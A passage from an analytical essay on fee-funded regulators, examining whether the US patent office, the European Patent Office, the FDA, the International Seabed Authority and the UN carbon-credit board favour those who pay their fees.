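This is stronger evidence than the comparisons between fields, because it shows how the same person behaves with more time and with less. Fees may still be part of the cause, since an office that charges $2,000 for work that costs at least $4,200 has a good reason to limit the hours spent on it. But an underfunded office that relied on taxes would face the same problem. The USPTO had 788,000 unexamined applications at the end of fiscal 2025, and its 2027 budget would pay for both 542 more posts in patent examining and "production incentives" for meeting targets. More examiners could mean more time for each application, but paying them for output could easily reduce it.

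### Who gains from a European grant?

The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications on behalf of 39 countries, and it too relies on renewal fees. While an application is pending, the applicant pays these to the EPO every year from the third year. After a grant, the owner pays the national patent office of each country where it wants to keep the patent in force, and those offices pass half of the money to the EPO. For the newer "unitary" patent, which covers a group of EU countries at once, the EPO collects the fees and passes half to the participating states.

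The same states govern the EPO. Their delegates, many of whom run national patent offices, sit on its Administrative Council, appoint its president and approve its budget. Those offices earn renewal income from every European patent that takes effect in their country, and nothing from a refusal. The EPO's incentive to grant is less clear, because it keeps the whole renewal fee until it decides on an application. But if its managers press examiners to grant more and faster, the governments that are supposed to supervise them have little financial reason to object.

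Staff and users of the European Patent Office (EPO) have complained about quality. In 2018 more than 900 examiners signed a petition protesting that production targets left them too little time to do their work properly, and four large German patent law firms made a similar complaint in an open letter. Since 2022 the Industry Patent Quality Charter, a group of big companies led by Siemens, has campaigned for more thorough searches and examinations. The EPO replies that most users in its surveys are satisfied.

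Fee payers rarely demand stricter treatment. Siemens owns many patents, but it also has to work around other companies' patents, so it suffers when the patent office is lenient toward its rivals. A boiler maker has much less to fear from a rival's faulty boiler. When fee payers are also harmed by bad decisions, they may put some useful pressure on the body they fund.

The examiners' complaints don't prove that revenue sharing lowers standards, since examiners have an interest in lighter targets. The EPO also spends considerably more on each application than the USPTO does, which is why Frakes and Wasserman use its decisions as a check on American ones. An office can evidently rely on renewal fees and still examine applications fairly thoroughly if it pays for enough examiner time.

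The USPTO might ease its finances by counting renewal fees from the date of the application, as the EPO does, rather than from the grant. Under the current schedule, a follow-up application filed late in an invention's life can produce a patent that expires before the largest fees fall due. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe's study suggested this change, among other options, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Fee Report* (2025). The USPTO has chosen a simpler fix, a surcharge of $2,700 on follow-up applications filed more than six years after the original and $4,000 on those filed more than nine years after.

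### Drug companies paid for speed

In the late 1980s the FDA typically took more than two years to review a new drug, and both AIDS activists and drug companies campaigned for faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees, and the FDA hired more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority applications within six. Both approvals and refusals count as decisions. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, due on submission.

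Application fees supply only about a fifth of the FDA's drug-fee income. The rest comes from an annual charge on approved products, about $440,000 each in 2026, which closely resembles a patent maintenance fee. But the FDA uses a formula in the law to calculate how much it may collect each year. It then divides that total among the products on the market, so one more approval lowers the charge on the others and leaves the FDA's income roughly unchanged.

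The deadlines have attracted more criticism than the fees themselves. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. These estimates are very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 27.8.

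FDA staff disputed the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Downing and colleagues, studied 222 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Just under a third later had a safety event, such as a withdrawal or a new warning, and such events were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved close to the deadline.

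One objection is that difficult drugs take longest to review, so they would cluster near the deadline and cause more safety problems later even if reviewers never hurried. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly answer it. They found that approvals in several countries also surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects. These dates have little to do with how difficult a drug is to review. The result supports the idea that rushing is dangerous, but also suggests that regulators rush for reasons unrelated to the deadlines industry negotiated.

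Faster reviews have large benefits too. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the first user-fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Some of these benefits might have come without fees. Carpenter and other colleagues (2003) found that reviews sped up as the FDA gained staff, whether companies or taxpayers paid the salaries.

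Congress authorises drug fees for five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry's trade associations agree on a package of fees and performance goals and present it to Congress, which is reluctant to reject it because the fees pay thousands of reviewers. During the talks, the FDA must publish minutes of its meetings with industry and hold monthly discussions with patient and consumer groups, but these groups do not take part in the bargaining. The current law expires at the end of September 2027. Talks on the next five years opened with a public meeting in July 2025, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027.

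The European Medicines Agency gets about nine-tenths of its income from fees, but EU legislation sets the fees and limits the assessment to 210 days, not counting the time a company spends answering questions. Industry can lobby over that legislation, but it doesn't negotiate with the agency every five years, as it does with the FDA in the United States. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016, and found that they eventually reached the same decision on 98%. The American industry's negotiations with the FDA therefore seem to have little effect on which drugs are eventually approved. The comparison cannot rule out that dependence on fees makes both agencies too lenient.

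### Contingency, shortage or a seat at the table?

Fees that depend on approval seem to do much harm only when an agency is short of money. The American patent office favoured applicants who brought in more fees mainly when its budget was tight, and the FDA's annual charge on approved drugs gives it little incentive to approve more because the total it collects is fixed in advance. For patents, the low examination fee is probably the bigger problem. The office has to fund current examinations with fees from patents it has already granted, and as applications increase, it must either let the queue grow or spend less time on each one.

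Negotiation gives payers influence over what they care about most, which for drug companies is speed. Patent applicants have less influence. Before setting fees, the USPTO must consider comments on its proposal from an advisory committee that represents its users, but it does not have to follow them. This check has also weakened. The Commerce Secretary disbanded the committee in March 2025, and in September 2026 it had only four of its nine voting members, according to IPWatchdog.

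In testimony to the Senate, Wasserman proposed raising examination fees to cover the full cost of examination and abolishing the issue fee. She and Frakes would keep maintenance fees, which encourage owners to give up patents they no longer need. They would separate that income from the office's budget and use some of it to subsidise small inventors. A large company would then pay at least $4,200 to apply instead of $2,000. Wasserman and Frakes expect the higher fee to deter few good applications, because lawyers charge far more than the office does.

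The USPTO did not take this advice in its latest fee rule, which keeps examination fees below the cost of examination. Its power to set fees expires on 12 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The House Judiciary Committee's *Renewal of USPTO Fee Setting Authority* (2026) lists Wasserman as a witness at the hearing on the question. In 2010, when critics feared that the office would raise its fees and do less work, the Intellectual Property Owners Association worried about giving it this power. The association now wants Congress to renew it. In *Extending USPTO's Fee-Setting Authority Under Section 10 of the America Invents Act* (2026), the association and two other groups that represent fee payers, AIPLA and INTA, argue that losing the power would be "an avoidable setback".

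## Has the International Seabed Authority been captured by the miners who pay it?

The International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body in Kingston, Jamaica, decides who may look for minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Critics have long accused it of being too close to the mining companies it licenses. Charges on licence holders supply about a fifth of its budget, and member states supply nearly all the rest. Most of the licence holders are themselves governments or state bodies, so the fees explain little of the alleged closeness. Royalties could matter far more, because the Authority is supposed to fund itself from them once mining begins.

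### Licensing the common heritage

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the international seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of humankind", which no state may claim. The Authority has to organise mining there, protect marine life from its effects and share the proceeds fairly among countries. Most commercial interest is in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the Pacific floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody has yet mined them commercially. The Authority has rules for exploration but is still negotiating those for mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), and 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause.

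All parties to the Convention belong to the Authority's Assembly, which sets general policy, approves the budget and elects the secretary-general. A Council of 36 states writes the rules and approves contracts. The Council elects the 41 experts of the Legal and Technical Commission, who examine applications and supervise the contractors. The Authority also has a Finance Committee, a secretariat, and a mining company, the Enterprise, that exists mostly on paper.

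A company that wants to explore must find a member state to sponsor it. The Commission reviews its application and makes a recommendation, and the Council decides. A 1994 agreement, which rich countries demanded before they would join, tilts that decision toward approval, regardless of what the applicant pays. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the application only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. One of those groups consists of four states that have invested heavily in seabed mining, so two of them can save an application that the other 34 members oppose. An application also succeeds automatically if the Council does not act on it within a set period, normally 60 days.

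### Who pays for the regulator?

An applicant for an exploration contract pays $500,000 up front. The Authority refunds whatever it does not spend on processing the application, so the fee gives it no reason to approve the contract.

Since 2013 contractors have also paid an annual charge for administering their contracts. In a financing report for its Finance Committee, the International Seabed Authority (2022) gave the charge as $80,000. In its first budget proposal for 2027–28, the International Seabed Authority (2026) expected the charge to raise $6.2 million over the two years, which works out at $100,000 a year for each of the 31 existing contracts.

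The current 2025–26 budget is $26.4 million, and contractors' charges make up about 18% of revenue, according to the International Seabed Authority's *30th Session Selected Decisions and Documents* (2025). Most of the rest comes from states' assessed contributions. The secretariat asked for $37.9 million for 2027–28, but the Finance Committee cut this to $30.7 million, and the Council endorsed the lower figure in July. If contractors still pay $6.2 million, their share will be about 20%, whereas WIPO gets 96% of its income from fees.

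The Authority has less trouble collecting its dues than the UN. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) lists 49 members at least two years behind, but most of them owe very little, and all debts from before 2026 total $573,000.

Most of the contracts do not belong to private companies, which weakens the accusation further. *Navigating private-sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority*, a study by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, reports that 22 contractors hold the 31 contracts, with the governments of India and South Korea holding three each. By U4's counts, between eight and ten contracts belong wholly or partly to private companies, so private miners supply at most about 7% of the budget.

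The best known of them is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Its subsidiaries Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML) have one contract each, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga respectively. Together they would pay $200,000 a year, or 1.3% of the new budget. If the Authority cancelled both contracts, it could bill its member states for the difference.

### What royalties would change

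Under the Convention, states pay for the Authority only until it has enough money from other sources. The 2022 financing report projects that mining revenue will eventually cover the whole administrative budget, including the cost of inspecting the mines. The draft mining rules it describes would charge $1 million for each application to mine and about $1 million a year for each mine in production. The annual fees from fifteen or sixteen mines would be enough to cover the new budget.

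Royalties would bring in much more. Members have not agreed on a rate, but suppose one mine sells $1 billion of metal a year and pays the Authority 4% of that. The royalty would be $40 million a year, more than two and a half times the Authority's annual spending. The Authority would lose that income if the Council refused permission for the mine or inspectors closed it. Royalties would therefore work like a contingent fee, unlike the present application fee, and would give the Authority a strong interest in more licensed mining.

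Whatever remained of the $40 million after the Authority's costs would go to member states, not the secretariat, and some of it would compensate developing countries whose own mines lose business. So the states that are supposed to restrain the secretariat would also profit from mining, much as the governments that supervise the European Patent Office profit from granted patents. Most would save very little on dues, since the smallest contributors pay about $1,000 a year. A share of the royalties might tempt them more, although dozens of countries that would be entitled to one have called for a pause.

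Even without royalties, the secretariat grows if mining goes ahead. In its 2026 budget proposal, it asked for 43% more money than in the previous two years, mainly to prepare for mining under rules that do not yet exist. It argued that waiting for the Council to settle those rules would leave the Authority "on the back foot". The Finance Committee allowed an increase of 16%. Members could weaken the link between mining and the secretariat's budget by continuing to pay for inspectors through their contributions and sending all royalties to a separate fund. A consultant has already drawn up a framework for a Common Heritage Fund to distribute the proceeds, but under the Convention, mining is still meant to fund its own regulator.

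### The case against Michael Lodge

Most of the accusations concern the years from 2017 to 2024, when Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, was secretary-general. In 2018 Lodge appeared in a promotional video for DeepGreen, as The Metals Company was then called. The Los Angeles Times drew wider attention to this in a 2022 article on the Authority's ties to the industry. Regulators often visit the companies they oversee, but appearing in a company's advertising helps the company raise money from investors.

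The complaint about data is more serious. A contractor from a rich country usually has to explore enough seabed for two mines and hand half of it back, along with its survey data. The Authority reserves that half for developing countries or the Enterprise. In August 2022 Eric Lipton of The New York Times reported, based on interviews and internal documents, that starting in 2007 the Authority had given data on some of the most valuable reserved areas to executives connected with The Metals Company. The company later gained access to such areas through its partnerships with small Pacific states. Lodge and the company denied any impropriety. The rules allow a developing country to work with a foreign company in a reserved area, but giving one company an early look at what those areas contain is much harder to justify.

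The Legal and Technical Commission also does most of its work in private, so outsiders cannot see why it recommends an application. The Authority defends this by saying that contractors' reports contain commercial secrets, and it publishes environmental data in an online database. The Convention forbids members of the Commission to have a financial interest in seabed mining. But governments nominate them, and a government that holds a contract can nominate one of its own officials.

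In 2023 a German minister, Franziska Brantner, wrote to Lodge to complain that he was taking sides in the Council's debate over how quickly to allow mining. Lodge rejected the charge as unsubstantiated. He had been open about his general view that the Convention requires the Authority to make mining possible under proper rules and that a moratorium would go against it.

In the 2024 election, Lodge sought a third term, nominated by Kiribati, which was then a partner of The Metals Company. Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, ran against him and promised more transparency. Lipton reported that Kiribati's ambassador had suggested Carvalho withdraw in return for a senior job at the Authority, and described allegations of payments for votes and misuse of the Authority's money. Lodge denied any part in the job offer and dismissed the other claims as anonymous gossip. Carvalho won by 79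 votes to 34, so whatever influence the industry had over the secretariat was not enough to keep its preferred candidate in office.

### A miner that went elsewhere

Carvalho took over in January 2025. In March, just before the final day of a Council meeting, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permission to mine under US law. The United States has never joined the Convention, and a 1980 US law lets the government license American companies to mine the international seabed. An executive order in April directed federal agencies to help them do so. Carvalho warned that mining without the Authority's permission would violate international law.

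In July 2025 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. On 5 June 2026 NORI sued the Authority at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, alleging a breach of due process. NORI wanted the court to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, which was due for renewal that July, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. TOML brought a parallel case. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that these are the first contentious cases to reach the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber.

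The Chamber issued temporary orders on 18 July. The judges unanimously told the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the contract renewal, and to give NORI the relevant information about the inquiry's procedures (ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026). Hong (2026) points out in *Before Exploitation Begins* that they did not suspend the inquiry. The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as an important development for the rule of law. The Authority replied in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that the orders did not prejudge the merits of the case.

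Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract for five years. Greenpeace and other critics were furious that a company seeking to bypass the Authority could keep its exclusive rights. Greenpeace also argued at the Council meeting that data NORI gathered under its international contract had informed the American applications. France, Germany and several other states accepted the extension on the understanding that it would not limit any later action against the company.

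The Council had little room to refuse the extension, lenient as it looks. The 1994 agreement entitles a contractor to an extension if it has tried in good faith to do its work but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Commission had found that NORI met the criteria, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Refusing because of an unfinished inquiry, two days after a court order on due process, would have been reckless. It is fairer to blame the Authority for how slowly the inquiry has moved. A year after the inquiry began, the Council gave the Commission until the second part of its next annual session to provide the contractors with the relevant information.

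The Metals Company has meanwhile made progress in Washington. The US ocean agency, NOAA, certified an exploration application from the company's subsidiary, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Mulkey (2026) reported in *How the courts could still sink Trump's deep-sea mining plans* that plaintiffs were still filing lawsuits over the administration's wider seabed plans in December.

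### Contractors in the room

Meanwhile, the Assembly was debating whether contractors could attend its meetings as observers, as 67 non-governmental organisations already can. In 2024 NORI and TOML created the Seafloor Mineral Developers Association, which applied for observer status as a non-profit and gave the same contact details as The Metals Company. The Assembly rejected the application after Vanuatu objected. At the same meeting, it granted observer status without discussion to an environmental consultancy that was working for The Metals Company in NORI's contract area.

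The association applied again for observer status in 2025. Chile and Costa Rica wanted to reserve that status for people who had no other way to take part, and Panama saw a conflict of interest. Nauru, Tonga, China and Singapore, all of which sponsor contractors, supported the application. The Assembly postponed a decision, asked for guidelines and let contractors attend its next session individually, as IISD reported. When the Assembly considered the draft guidelines in July 2026, many delegates were sceptical of giving contractors observer status, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Assembly adopted only an interim arrangement for that session.

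Contractors already have better access than observer status would give them. According to U4, states routinely include contractors' staff in their delegations as technical advisers, and sometimes let them address the Council. In 2025 the Council held small closed negotiations on difficult parts of the mining rules, which contractors accredited by a state could attend but environmental groups could not. A contractor that is itself a government may even have a vote. A rule on observers would not change any of this. To do that, members would have to require delegations to disclose which of their advisers work for contractors, and exclude those advisers from talks about their employers' obligations.

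### How much do fees explain?

Fees explain almost none of the conduct that critics object to. The reported data sharing began in 2007, six years before the annual charge existed. Contractors' share of the budget fell only from about 22% in 2023–24, under Lodge, to 18% in the next budget, while the Authority's relationship with The Metals Company went from friendly to litigious. A new secretary-general and the company's turn to the US government explain that change much better.

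The Authority's mandate explains more of its closeness to contractors than its fees do. Lodge had a point when he said that the Convention expects mining to happen, and an official who believes that will naturally see contractors as partners. Any regulator told both to develop an industry and to protect the public from it would have the same difficulty, even if taxpayers covered all its costs.

Sponsoring states have more influence over the Authority than the companies could gain through their payments. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gives the Council two years to finish the mining rules once a member says that a company it sponsors intends to apply. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider an application anyway. This let a country of about 12,000 people set the timetable for the whole Authority. But the deadline passed in July 2023, and three years later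 the Council still had no rules. This is probably the strongest evidence against capture, since an Authority under the miners' control would have given them the rules they need. However, it is better evidence about the Council, where opponents of mining can delay decisions, than about the secretariat.

The Authority's reliance on contractors' data may be the most lasting problem. Contractors supply most of what is known about the areas they hope to mine, and they have been the main source of information for the financial models behind the proposed royalties. The Authority can't easily check this information. In the revised budget, the International Seabed Authority (2026) set aside $414,500 over two years to promote marine research, which might pay for a week or two on a deep-sea research ship. The Authority depends on the industry's data partly because its member states do not pay for independent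 surveys. Replacing the contractors' charge with higher dues would not help unless states also paid for those surveys.

The Authority's problems have continued since Lodge left. In July 2026 the Finance Committee expressed "grave concern" at some of the secretariat's answers to its questions, and noted 19 legal cases brought by staff whom the Authority had dismissed in January 2025. These are failures of management and openness, and nothing suggests that miners caused them.

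The lawsuits from NORI and TOML show that The Metals Company could not get what it wanted from the Authority by asking, but they are weaker evidence of the Authority's independence than they seem. The company is the Authority's most prominent private contractor, but India and South Korea each hold more contracts, so the Authority has not defied its largest payer. The Authority also has its own reason to oppose the company. If an American permit is enough to mine the international seabed, miners can choose the more lenient regulator, and the Authority may never collect a royalty. A secretariat eager for mining under its own licences would therefore resist The Metals Company as firmly as one wary of all mining. A better test will come when a contractor that has stayed within the system applies to mine and the Authority stands to earn a large royalty by approving.

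## What happened when a United Nations board certified carbon credits for a fee?

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, set emission limits for industrialised countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let a project in a developing country earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it kept out of the air, and sell the credits to a government or company that had to meet a limit. Developers paid private firms, called validators, to check their projects, and a UN board funded itself by charging for the credits it issued. For some years the board took in more money than it could spend. Many of the credits were probably for emission cuts that would have happened anyway, although weak rules and the difficulty of checking explain this at least as much as the fees do.

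### From design document to credits

Suppose a developer plans a wind farm that should avoid 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The developer writes a design document, using a calculation method the board has approved, and gets the host government's consent. It then hires a validator, which publishes the document for comment, examines it and, if satisfied, asks the board to register the project. Once the farm is running, the developer measures the farm's output and hires a second validator to verify the emission cuts and request credits.

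The CDM Executive Board charged $0.10 for each of the first 15,000 credits in a year and $0.20 for each one after that, according to its *Guidelines on the registration fee schedule for proposed project activities*. For 100,000 credits, this comes to $18,500, which the developer paid at registration as an advance on the first year's charge. The board capped the advance at $350,000 and charged nothing at other stages, according to a technical paper by the UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat. Validators set their own prices.

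| Step | Paid to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the design | First validator | $30,000 |
| Registration (advance) | UN board | $18,500 |
| Seven yearly verifications | Second validator | $105,000 |
| Issue of 700,000 credits, less the advance | UN board | $111,000 |
| Total | | $264,500 |

The board would earn $129,500 from this wind farm if it approved every request, and at most $18,500 if it refused to register the project, so its fee was contingent on its decisions. The validators could charge their fee regardless of what they concluded, but the developer chose them and could hire a different validator for its next project.

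Validators also paid for their own licensing. The CDM Executive Board's *Indicative level of fees for the CDM AT Members* lists what an applicant owed the UN team that examined it, such as $2,400 for an on-site assessment. The board's accreditation panel picked the team and the price was fixed, so the applicant could not choose a lenient examiner.

### Would it have happened anyway?

An emission cut is "additional" if it would not have happened without the credits. This matters because the buyer of a credit may emit one more tonne. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, selling its credits raises the world's emissions.

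Nobody can observe what would have happened without the credits, so developers had to argue on paper that their projects needed them, usually with an investment analysis. Many Chinese wind projects used a benchmark return of 8%, so a developer might forecast 7% without credits and 8.5% with them, and conclude that the credits made the difference. But a more pessimistic assumption about wind speeds or electricity prices can lower a forecast from 8.5% to 7%, and the developer knows far more about both than the validator does. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio, because for large power projects the credits changed the return less than ordinary uncertainty did. Developers could also cite non-financial barriers, which validators found even harder to verify.

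Certification mistakes carried no market penalty. Lund (2010) points out in *Dysfunctional Delegation* that neither buyers nor sellers had an interest in the emission cuts themselves, only in the right to them. A worthless credit met a legal limit as well as a good one, so its buyer faced nothing like the risk of owning a bad boiler, which may burst. The chance of exposure, p in the boiler example, was close to zero unless the board looked for bad credits.

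### The board suspends its validators

In November 2008 the board suspended DNV, a Norwegian firm better known for inspecting ships. DNV had validated about half of the projects that applied for registration, according to International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*. The board's spot check in Oslo had found five faults, which are listed in the CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV*. For instance, DNV could not show that its named experts had contributed to the validations they were listed on, and an unqualified person had approved one verification.

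SGS United Kingdom followed in September 2009. The board had noticed that SGS's submissions on one project contradicted each other, and a spot check found that the firm's internal reviewers had missed the contradiction, according to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions*. The board did not think the contradiction had affected the number of credits already issued.

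The March 2010 suspension of the German firm TÜV SÜD is more revealing than the DNV and SGS cases because it concerned the firm's verdicts on projects rather than qualifications and paperwork. TÜV SÜD had validated nearly a fifth of all projects, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*, which also reports the suspension of a much smaller firm, KEMCO. Assessors found that TÜV SÜD had given some projects a positive opinion despite its own concerns about their additionality. The CDM Executive Board agreed that this cast doubt on the firm's ability to resist "undue pressure", as recorded in its *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension*. The board could probably establish what had happened only because the firm's doubts had left some trace, so a validator that never wrote its doubts down would have been much harder to catch.

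The suspension did TÜV SÜD only limited harm. The company could keep working under existing contracts and answer questions about earlier requests, but it could not submit new requests, and it had six months to correct its faults. It also kept uploading design documents, which the terms of the suspension forbade, according to CDM Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension*.

The board had to be careful about suspending validators because it had few to spare. In late 2008 some sectors had three or fewer, and the shortage delayed the issue of credits. By September 2009 the board had raised the number of validators from 19 to 27. The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) welcomes the extra competition and notes that the board could now suspend one or two firms and still leave developers enough choice. The larger pool made the threat of suspension more credible,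 but it also gave developers more room to shop around.

The panel considered having the board hire the validators itself, and accepted that this would remove the temptation to please developers. But it objected that validators could not plan their staffing, that the board might unknowingly appoint a firm with ties to the project, and that firms would dispute how the board shared out the work. Someone would also have to decide who was liable for mistakes and how to pay the validators. The panel recommended that developers keep hiring them. Apart from liability, these are mostly administrative problems, and a board with a growing surplus could have afforded to work on them. Five years later, Carbon Market Watch (2014), a campaign group, was still asking for a UN body to assign and pay validators.

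Validators had rejected or terminated 437 applications, according to UN data cited in River Resource Hub's *CDM Auditors Flunking Additionality*. But when a validator quietly ends a contract, the developer can usually try another validator, so the 437 cases are weaker evidence of strictness than they look. Refusing a project could also get an auditor sued. Under a different carbon scheme, one developer sued an auditor in a Chinese court for not recommending its project, according to DW's *The carbon trade*.

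### How many projects were additional?

Lambert Schneider estimated in Öko-Institut's *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* (2007) that additionality was unlikely or questionable for roughly 40% of registered projects, which accounted for about 20% of the credits. This early estimate was based on interviews and 93 randomly chosen projects.

Nine years later, a much harsher study by Cames and colleagues for the European Commission found that 85% of projects, and 73% of the credits that projects could supply from 2013 to 2020, had a low likelihood of being both additional and correctly counted. Only 2% of projects had a high likelihood. The results were worse partly because the mix of projects had changed. In 2007 about two-thirds of credits came from projects with no other income, such as plants that destroyed industrial waste gases. By 2013 most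 of the supply came from projects that also sold electricity or saved fuel, so there was more reason to carry them out without credits.

Cames and colleagues based the 85% figure on the rules and samples of project documents, grading whole types of project rather than individual projects. Wind and hydropower make up 77% of the projects they covered, so if their grades for those two types were wrong, the share with a low likelihood would fall from 85% to 8%. Carbon Market Watch (2017) warned that the doubtful credits could add over 3.5 billion tonnes of emissions. That is an upper limit, which assumes that projects would claim every possible credit, that buyers would use them all, and that none of the doubtful ones was real.

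IETA (2017), an emissions trading industry association whose members include auditors, objected strongly to the study, calling it a flawed desk review with little input from developers. It argued that many projects that look profitable on paper are never built because banks and utilities in poorer countries favour conventional power. That is true, but income from credits was small compared with the cost of a dam or wind farm, so it is hard to see how it often overcame such obstacles. IETA had a better point about the projects that stalled when credit prices fell, especially in Africa, since these evidently needed the money. Opinions differed so much that Germany's environment ministry had a separate group of experts review the study, according to Carbon Mechanisms.

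Even if the harsh estimate is right, it doesn't show that validators sold their verdicts. The board had listed technologies that automatically counted as additional, including some that governments already subsidised or required, so even an honest validator had to pass projects that used them. Cames and colleagues found that the board's reforms mostly helped good projects get through and did little to keep bad ones out. Having the board hire the validators would not have changed that.

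### Too much money, then no customers

The board depended on fees almost from the start. A budget presented in December 2007 drew $21.9 million of its $22.6 million from fees, according to UNFCCC. *More Resources*, a book chapter on the secretariat that serves the board, reports a total inflow of over $350 million within a decade. By 2012 the CDM's annual income exceeded the secretariat's entire budget. A large surplus built up because governments had ruled that the money could be spent only on the CDM, and the secretariat could not find enough qualified people to hire.

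*More Resources* (2024) describes how the secretariat used its new staff to take over work from outside experts. From 2007 it screened proposed calculation methods, and by late 2012 it could officially propose methods and was also the only body systematically involved in checking their quality. This probably made new methods less strict. But the secretariat also took over revising existing methods, which developers had usually wanted to loosen, and probably made those stricter. One might have expected a body that earned money on every credit to loosen both.

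Europe, the main buyer, then banned some kinds of credit and capped the use of others, and the price fell from €12 in early 2011 to €0.40 in early 2013. The wind farm's 700,000 credits would have been worth €8.4 million at the first price but only €280,000, or about $370,000, at the second, and the fees in the table would have taken most of that smaller sum. New registrations nearly stopped.

Because of the surplus, the secretariat did not have to react quickly. It kept a large CDM staff until late 2015, wrote more rules for a market with hardly any projects, opened regional offices and tried to find buyers for credits. It had also started a loan scheme for developers in 2012, which paid out $3.7 million in 63 loans, more than 20 of which were expected to be written off completely. *More Resources* interprets much of this as an attempt to buy time until the market recovered. Reserves are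 supposed to let a fee-funded body refuse a customer without fear. The board's reserves did protect it from both its customers and its member governments, but they also paid for years of work that few people wanted.

The CDM now handles only claims for emission cuts made before 2021. It received 35 requests to issue credits to individual projects in 2025, against a forecast of 300, and issued 7.3 million credits in all, according to UNFCCC's *Status of CDM-MAP 2024–2025 implementation*. At a fee of $0.20 each, those credits would bring in less than $1.5 million. Carbon Pulse's *COP30* (2025) reported that governments agreed that November to move nearly $30 million from the CDM to its successor.

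### The successor under the Paris Agreement

Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement created the new mechanism, which a Supervisory Body runs. Its charges resemble the old ones. UNFCCC's *Appropriate levels of the share of proceeds for administrative expenses* recommends a registration fee of at most $2,000 for the smallest projects and $6,000 for the next size up. One option in UNFCCC's *Analysis on the structure and levels of share of proceeds* uses the same figures and adds $12,000 for projects above 50,000 tonnes a year and $0.20 for every credit. On those terms the wind farm would pay up to $152,000 over seven years, and $140,000 of that would still depend on credits being issued.

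Control of validators has changed little. The Supervisory Body licenses them and can suspend them, but developers still choose and pay them, and many are the same firms as before. The more important new check comes from host governments. Under Kyoto, developing countries had no emission limits and lost nothing by exporting a worthless credit. Under the Paris Agreement, every country has a climate target, and a country that lets a credit be used toward another country's target must add the credited tonne back to its own emissions. Host governments therefore have a reason to refuse doubtful projects, regardless of who pays the validator. Cames and colleagues warn that this check works only where the host country's target is demanding.

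The mechanism approved its first credits in February 2026, for a programme that had distributed nearly a million efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. The programme had transferred from the CDM, and Cames and colleagues had already judged that cookstove projects considerably overstated their emission cuts. Because of the civil war, the verifier did not visit. It relied on 22 online interviews, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026), and authorities under the military junta were responsible for monitoring during nearly all of the period. In October more than 130 groups asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits. An independently paid verifier could not have travelled safely either, so the Supervisory Body's willingness to accept remote checks in a war zone is a bigger problem here than the verifier's fee.

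An extended deadline meant that roughly a billion credits from older CDM projects could still enter the new mechanism, according to Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4*. At $0.20 each, they would bring in about $200 million in fees, nearly seven times what the new mechanism is inheriting from the old one. But far fewer credits may arrive. *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline* (Jain, 2026) reported in July that host governments' decisions were shrinking the list of projects, and that a backlog and the slow release of new calculation methods were holding back supply.

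## What went wrong when bond issuers paid for their own ratings?

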